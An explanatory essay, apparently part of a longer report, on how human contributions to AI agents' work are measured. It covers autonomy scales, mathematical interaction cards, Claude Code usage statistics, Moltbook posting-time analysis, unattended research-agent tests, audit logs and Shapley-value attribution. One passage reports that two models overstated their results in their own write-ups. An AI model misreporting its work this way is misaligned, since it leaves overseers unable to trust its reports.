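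The agents would have done a huge amount of work, because published proofs leave out steps that specialists find obvious and rely on many earlier results, each of which also needs a formal proof. But people had supplied the central ideas some thirty years earlier. The human share is therefore much larger if it includes the argument that the agents could draw on than if it includes only work done during the ten days.

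If the agents ran day and night and the researcher worked 12 hours a day, the agents would have worked 40 × 24 × 10 = 9,600 hours and the researcher 120, or 1.25 per cent as many. Nobody could have watched most of the agents' work closely, which limits how much detailed steering the researcher could have done. Even brief steering could still have mattered a great deal. Deciding how to split the theorem into parts might take an hour and shape everything that follows, just as Team ViGIR's single decision to crawl earned it most of its points for the rough ground.

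### What outsiders could have found out

The investor who bought something through Nate's app could confirm that the purchase succeeded. Timing several purchases might have revealed more. Saniger allegedly told another fund that an order took ten seconds on average, and the SEC says that manual processing would have taken substantially longer. An investor could have used an email address unknown to Nate and ordered from little-known websites in the middle of the night in Manila. Long and irregular delays would have been a warning sign, though slow websites can cause them too. To learn the actual automation rate, the investor needed to see the dashboard or the order records. The technology news site The Information raised the first public doubts in June 2022, almost two years after the app's public launch.

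At Presto's restaurants, customers heard a synthetic voice, and neither they nor the kitchen could see the worker abroad who typed in the order. A financial analyst who followed the company assumed that its "non-intervention" rate counted any human help as an intervention, and learned otherwise only from the November 2023 filing. *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023), a Bloomberg report in The Star, also relied on the filings, as well as on changes in Presto's marketing. To interpret the rate, an investor would have had to ask whose interventions the company counted, and would have needed records to check the answer.

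Guests at Tesla's event had a better chance of detecting human help than people watching the webcast, because they could talk to the robots. When one guest asked a bartending robot whether someone was controlling it, the voice replied, "Today, I am assisted by a human. I'm not yet fully autonomous." The news site Electrek also spotted an employee with a signalling device near each robot, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*. A guest could conclude from this that people were helping, but not which movements they controlled. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, did not notice the help and said afterwards that he had been "fooled". No one outside Tesla could confirm that the robots walked by themselves.

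Stern could report on NEO's operator because 1X did not hide the operator. Customers could tell from the order page that some chores would need a remote worker, but they could not find out how many chores until the robots arrived. An owner can then test which chores the robot does on its own by asking for them outside the scheduled sessions, provided that 1X's staff have no other way to control it.

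Anyone with the files and enough computing power can check that a Lean proof is correct without trusting the people who published it. But they cannot tell from the files who contributed which ideas, because a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, suggestions and changes of direction. To find out, they would need all the messages between the mathematician and the model.

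## How human input to AI agents is measured

Outsiders could answer most questions about who did the work if they had the messages between a mathematician and a model, or the order records of a company such as Nate, but they rarely see such records. Since 2025, researchers have instead classified agents by what the user still has to do, published summaries of their own prompts, counted approvals and interruptions, and checked the timing of posts for signs of human steering. Some have removed the person to see what the agent could do alone.

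### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels and illustrates them with a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
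|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and calls on the agent for search terms, summaries or code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, for example at a login page, or needs permission |
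| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot steer it |

The levels describe how people have designed an agent, which is separate from how capable it is. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has a low level, and a simple program that runs unattended all day has a high one.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts some tasks alone. If it scores below a pass mark, a person is available to approve or reject its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and helps more in each later round until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

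This test is only a sketch, and its result would depend heavily on the pass mark. An agent that completes 30 per cent of its tasks alone and 80 per cent with advice would be at level 5 if the pass mark were 25 per cent, but at level 3 if it were 75 per cent, assuming the agent couldn't reach 75 per cent with approvals alone.

A bigger problem is that the levels describe only the role of the user, whom Feng, McDonald and Zhang define as whoever makes the initial request. A shopper who tapped "buy" in Nate's app had almost nothing else to do, so the app would have looked highly autonomous even if contractors were filling in the forms, as prosecutors allege. To rule out such hidden help, an evaluator would have to run the agent on a computer that its developer could not access.

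Feng, McDonald and Zhang also want an independent body to issue certificates stating the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent operates. These certificates would help a regulator who worries about agents acting unsupervised. Nate's investors instead needed a guarantee that the app required no more than a certain amount of human help.

Levels on different scales don't match. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. At level 4, the top level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a researcher still reviews the work occasionally and corrects its course. That would probably be level 3 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation. The Defense Science Board's objection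 to them still applies, because an agent can work alone for an hour and then need a person to choose every step.

### Cards for mathematical results

In mathematics, the people who obtained a result can describe how they did it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for these descriptions in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. They work with Google DeepMind on Aletheia, an agent with one part that writes a solution, another that checks it and a third that revises it.

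One scale sorts mathematical results into three levels by how much people and AI contributed. At level H, people produced the core mathematics and AI played a minor part. At level C, both contributed something essential. At level A, AI produced all the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention". A separate scale, from 0 to 4, rates how important the result is, so that a trivial theorem an agent proved alone is not mistaken for a breakthrough.

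Feng, Trinh and colleagues also drew up a "human-AI interaction card" for three of their papers, a short table of what people asked and what the AI answered. One of these papers, which they place at level A, calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights. Its card has three human entries. The mathematicians asked for the eigenweights of one family of groups and, after a correct answer, asked for those of a second family and then a third.

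They also describe the result as free of human intervention, which is true only if posing the problem does not count. After an earlier model had solved a special case of this problem, people chose it, asked the two follow-up questions and wrote the final paper. None of that seems to have supplied a mathematical idea, so level A is reasonable. But the authors have to judge what counts as "essential" in its definition, and the card lets readers check that judgement.

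Later accounts can repeat the label without the card. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) repeats that Aletheia produced the mathematics "without any human intervention" and adds that it completed the whole research process "entirely independently". Press reports of the Trials similarly described the bonus for avoiding a reset as one for avoiding human intervention.

The cards are also less complete than they look. The second card covers a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo on models of gas molecules. Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and the two mathematicians worked out the details. According to a footnote elsewhere, they had given the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful, but the card omits those attempts. The card and the main text also name different versions of Google's Gemini model for the first step.

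The third card condenses a long exchange about a generalised version of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems into three human entries. When Feng, Trinh and colleagues later wanted to repeat the exchange with another model, they found it "too messy to replicate exactly".

A card is therefore a summary written by people with an interest in the result. Feng, Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate, and that mathematicians now do too, because crediting AI brings them publicity. Their best safeguard is the raw prompts and outputs they published alongside the cards.

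### How long Claude Code runs without a person

A company that operates an agent can record what its users do instead of asking them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, to measure how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. An agent appears less autonomous when a faster model finishes the same job sooner, and more autonomous when users set it harder jobs. Duration also doesn't measure what the person typed beforehand. A 45-minute stretch may follow one vague sentence or a page of instructions that took all morning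 to write.

Experienced Claude Code users appeared to give the agent more freedom when judged by approvals, but to steer it more when judged by interruptions. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of stretches of the agent's work that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent.

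Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. By that account, MIT's operators at the Trials supervised their robot as beginners do, but they had better reasons to, because the robot could fall over.

Neither count measures what the person contributed. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow or stuck, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. Only the first kind clearly adds to the work. Some important human decisions are not counted as interruptions. When the agent stopped by itself, the most common reason (35 per cent) was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which may take one keystroke to answer but determine whether the project succeeds.

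Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less help, but its users also had four months to learn how to instruct it.

For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic sees only individual actions, not whole sessions. It used Claude to infer from context whether a person was involved in each action. Claude classified 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones as having human involvement. Checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. However, if a customer's employees reviewed the work later in the customer's own software, Anthropic could not see that review.

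### Posting times on Moltbook

Anyone without access to the company's records has to infer human help from the agents' behaviour. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, officially let only AI agents post. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out which accounts people had been steering.

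Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, in this case every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can also tell the agent to post at any moment. Li reasoned that agents left to themselves would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would disturb the rhythm. The measure for each account was the coefficient of variation,

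*CV* = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

An account with gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours has a coefficient of variation of 0.09. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average gap and a coefficient of 1.4. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li also traced six famous phenomena to the first accounts that posted about them, none of which was clearly regular. The religion, the cryptocurrency promotion and the posts about consciousness started with irregular accounts, while the first manifesto came from an account in the unclear range.

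The method can mistake an agent for a person, however. If an agent wakes every four hours but posts only with probability *p* each time, its coefficient of variation will tend towards

√(1 − *p*).

Such an agent must post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. One that posts half the time has a coefficient of 0.71, which is in the unclear range, even though no human has intervened. A technical failure has a larger effect. If it causes one 44-hour gap alongside twenty gaps of exactly four hours, the coefficient is about 1.4 when the calculation includes the long gap.

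Some such irregularities certainly occurred. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that its researchers ran on Moltbook every 20 minutes and restarted by hand after server trouble, sometimes at a different frequency. In those cases a person changed the timing of the posts but did not choose their wording.

An account that posts at regular intervals can still express its owner's ideas. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and rules for posting. An owner who wants a manifesto can request it in the file without doing anything further.

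Li had no accounts whose owners' behaviour was known, so could not test the method directly. Instead, Li's main check used a security breach that took the site offline. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. Afterwards, every agent needed new login credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and Li concluded that people had returned first.

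But Li says regular accounts rose after the restart because self-running agents needed no manual work and resumed before people did. The two explanations contradict each other. If all agents needed a person to log them in again, a quick return shows that an owner was paying attention, not that the owner told the agent what to write.

Timing can sometimes show that software posted comments. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account called eudaemon_0 that left comments of 500 to 760 characters within milliseconds of each other. Nobody types that fast, but a person may still have chosen what the comments were about.

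The timing data do not fully support Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The study also leaves out the 82 per cent of accounts that had posted fewer than five times. It does give good reason to doubt that agents came up with a religion by themselves, since nobody had shown that the accounts behind the religion were running unattended.

### Taking the person away

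Researchers can avoid having to reconstruct human input afterwards by giving an agent a task and leaving it alone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the questions behind two unpublished AI papers so that the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as if they had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

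Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas but dropped the most ambitious ones after small experiments, and they answered criticism by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half their model-use budget unspent.

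People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable rewrite. The negative result is more convincing because the agents failed even with this help. If the authors had accepted the papers, a sceptic could reasonably have asked how much the extra day and the rewrite contributed.

The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures.

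Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a numerical target instead of graders. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one they have never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent.

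Both models overstated these results in their write-ups. An agent's own report of its success, or of the human help it received, is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what happened.

Results like these go out of date quickly, but newer models have not closed the gap everywhere. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI later gave six models, these two among them, real tasks from its staff's work, and that none met its standard for employees.

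A test without people shows what an agent can do alone, under particular conditions and with a particular budget. It can't show who did what in a project where a person took part. We don't know whether the two rejected papers would have become good ones if a researcher had spent ten minutes on the second day telling the agent to go back to its first idea.

### Which lessons of the Trials carry over

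A count of interventions depends heavily on how "intervention" is defined. At the Trials it meant a physical reset, and Presto later used "non-intervention" for orders that its workers abroad had typed in. Counts for AI agents need the same care. Kirgis and colleagues counted their bug fix as one intervention, but it installed an automatic reset that restarted the agents 19 times over the two runs. They also supplied passwords and set up the agents' storage, which are not among the three interventions they counted. They disclosed all this, and their description is much more useful than the count. A report on an agent should list what people did and let readers decide what matters.

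A run log is a complete, time-stamped record of what the machine did and what people sent it. Keeping one is easier with agents than it was with robots, because nearly everything an agent receives is already text on a computer. Anthropic could study its users' approvals because its software recorded them, and a later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. The log should include approvals, restarts and edits to the finished work, as well as messages that seem to have no content.

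Kirgis and colleagues report that the published results for GPT-5.5 on the PostTrainBench benchmark include a note that people told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, they had a program do this automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol would look more independent in a log of human messages, although it also had to be told to continue.

Reports should also include failed runs. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the one that gets in. Feng, Trinh and colleagues reported the failures too when they ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a website listed as open. Aletheia produced 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could classify 200 of them as right or wrong. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 50 were correct only under a reading that Erdős had not intended.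 The other 13 answered the intended question, but nine of those problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia therefore found something new on four of the 700 problems, a success rate that readers could not have worked out from a press release about the four alone.

Choosing the better answer from even two attempts can raise a score. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran two versions of Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems, without any human help during the runs. By majority opinion of the experts, one version solved four problems and the other solved five. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six. All three numbers are correct, but someone with only one run should expect four or five.

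DARPA's idea of metering the data link between people and machine works poorly for AI agents. It was already a rough guide for robots, since the team that used little data at the Trials might have had either a capable robot or operators who used the link sparingly. With agents, one short hint can contain the decisive idea. Aletheia solved the eigenweights problem using the Murnaghan–Nakayama rule and other techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had posed the problem. If a person had suggested the rule, the message "Use the Murnaghan–Nakayama rule" would have taken about 250 bits, less than a third of what it takes to specify one posture of an Atlas robot. A user who pastes in a long error message sends thousands of times more data and may contribute nothing.

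Measuring human input is informative even when the amount is zero. If nobody can send the agent anything, as in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, nobody helped it during the run.

Neither the meter nor the log records help given before the run. Some teams at the Trials arrived with their footsteps already planned, and people who build agents can prepare them in much the same way. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) reports five runs in which an agent chose a question, studied it and wrote a paper with no research input from people. Fujimura also reports all 13 of the development runs that came first, which were used to settle on a research area. During these, Fujimura reworded the sentence or two that told the agent its research area, and the agent's topics shifted a great deal when the wording changed. The logs of the five final runs would accurately show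 an agent working alone, but not the 13 runs a person had spent learning which area to give it.

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a scaffold by removing it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the three eigenweights questions to Deep Think, a simpler system built on the same underlying model, with a similar amount of computing, and it failed all three. The human-designed arrangement of writer, checker and reviser therefore probably made the difference, though one comparison on three related questions is weak evidence.

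Human input that enters through training is harder to remove. For four of the Erdős problems, people found an earlier solution in the literature after Aletheia had produced its own. Feng, Trinh and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied these solutions during the run. The logs cover only the run, so the researchers could not rule out that the model may have absorbed the ideas in training, and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism".

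### Trade secrets, private data and outside auditors

Companies have reasonable objections to publishing full logs. Competitors could quickly copy a scaffold's instructions, which may have taken months to develop. Logs may also contain customers' code, medical details or passwords. In one run by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among its project files. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions behind their own statistics. Even Kirgis and colleagues, who favour openness, withheld the detailed logs for one of their two papers because the original research was still unpublished.

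An outside auditor can answer much of this objection by inspecting the log in confidence and publishing only the conclusions. The auditor might report that people sent 14 messages during a run, that two of the messages suggested a method, and that the company discarded six earlier runs. The report would not reveal the method or the instructions.

Similar arrangements already exist for testing what models can do. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement and used test scores that OpenAI shared. METR was able to say that it did not consider its own main measurement robust. But OpenAI had to approve the published account, so readers have to trust that OpenAI did not remove anything important. Before seeing the log, an auditor of human help would need to secure the right to publish a conclusion that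 the company dislikes.

The auditor also has to know that the log is complete. When the run ends, a company can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. This exposes later edits, but not hints that someone passed to the agent through an unrecorded channel. Repeating the run on the auditor's own computers would be more convincing. However, research problems can be used for only one such test, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues point out, because an agent with internet access can look up the solution once someone has published it.

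### Why no single percentage follows

Suppose that an auditor has a complete log and can also repeat the work as often as necessary, with and without the person. It would still be impossible to derive a figure for how autonomous the agent was without adding an assumption. Take an invented set of research problems with these results:

| Who works on the problems | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% |
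| Agent alone | 30% |
| Person and agent together | 80% |

The person alone succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the agent alone 30 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. Adding the agent therefore raises the success rate by 60 points, and adding the person raises it by 50. These contributions total 110 points, but there are only 80 to divide between them.

The sum is too large because some of the success depends on both of them:

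80 − 30 − 20 = 30 points.

Each calculation credits all 30 of those points to whoever joins last. The sum can also be too small. If the person and the agent could each solve 70 per cent alone and 80 per cent together, each would add only 10 points to the other's score.

One remedy is to average over the two orders in which they could join. In the original example, the agent contributes 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, while the person contributes 20 or 50:

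agent: (30 + 60) / 2 = 45

person: (20 + 50) / 2 = 35.

These shares add up to the full 80. Economists call the result the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, and use it to divide the gains from cooperation. On this basis, a company could say that its agent did 45/80, or about 56 per cent, of the work.

But averaging is a convention. With two contributors, it splits the 30 shared points equally, which the three success rates don't require. Someone who thinks the person only brought out abilities the agent already had might give the agent all 30 points, raising its share to 75 per cent. Giving them all to the person, on the view that the agent was merely a tool, would lower the agent's share to 37.5 per cent.

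The agent's share also depends on the person, even when the agent stays the same. An expert who replaces the first person might solve 60 per cent of the problems alone and still only 80 per cent with the agent. The agent would then contribute 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 25, so its share would fall to about 31 per cent.

All these numbers are averages over many problems. A single published proof has no success rate to divide between the human and the AI, only a record of who suggested what.

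The three success rates are more useful than any percentage derived from them. The 30 per cent rate is the relevant one for someone who plans to leave the agent unattended. Anyone planning to work alongside it should look at the 80 per cent rate and find out who the person in the test was.
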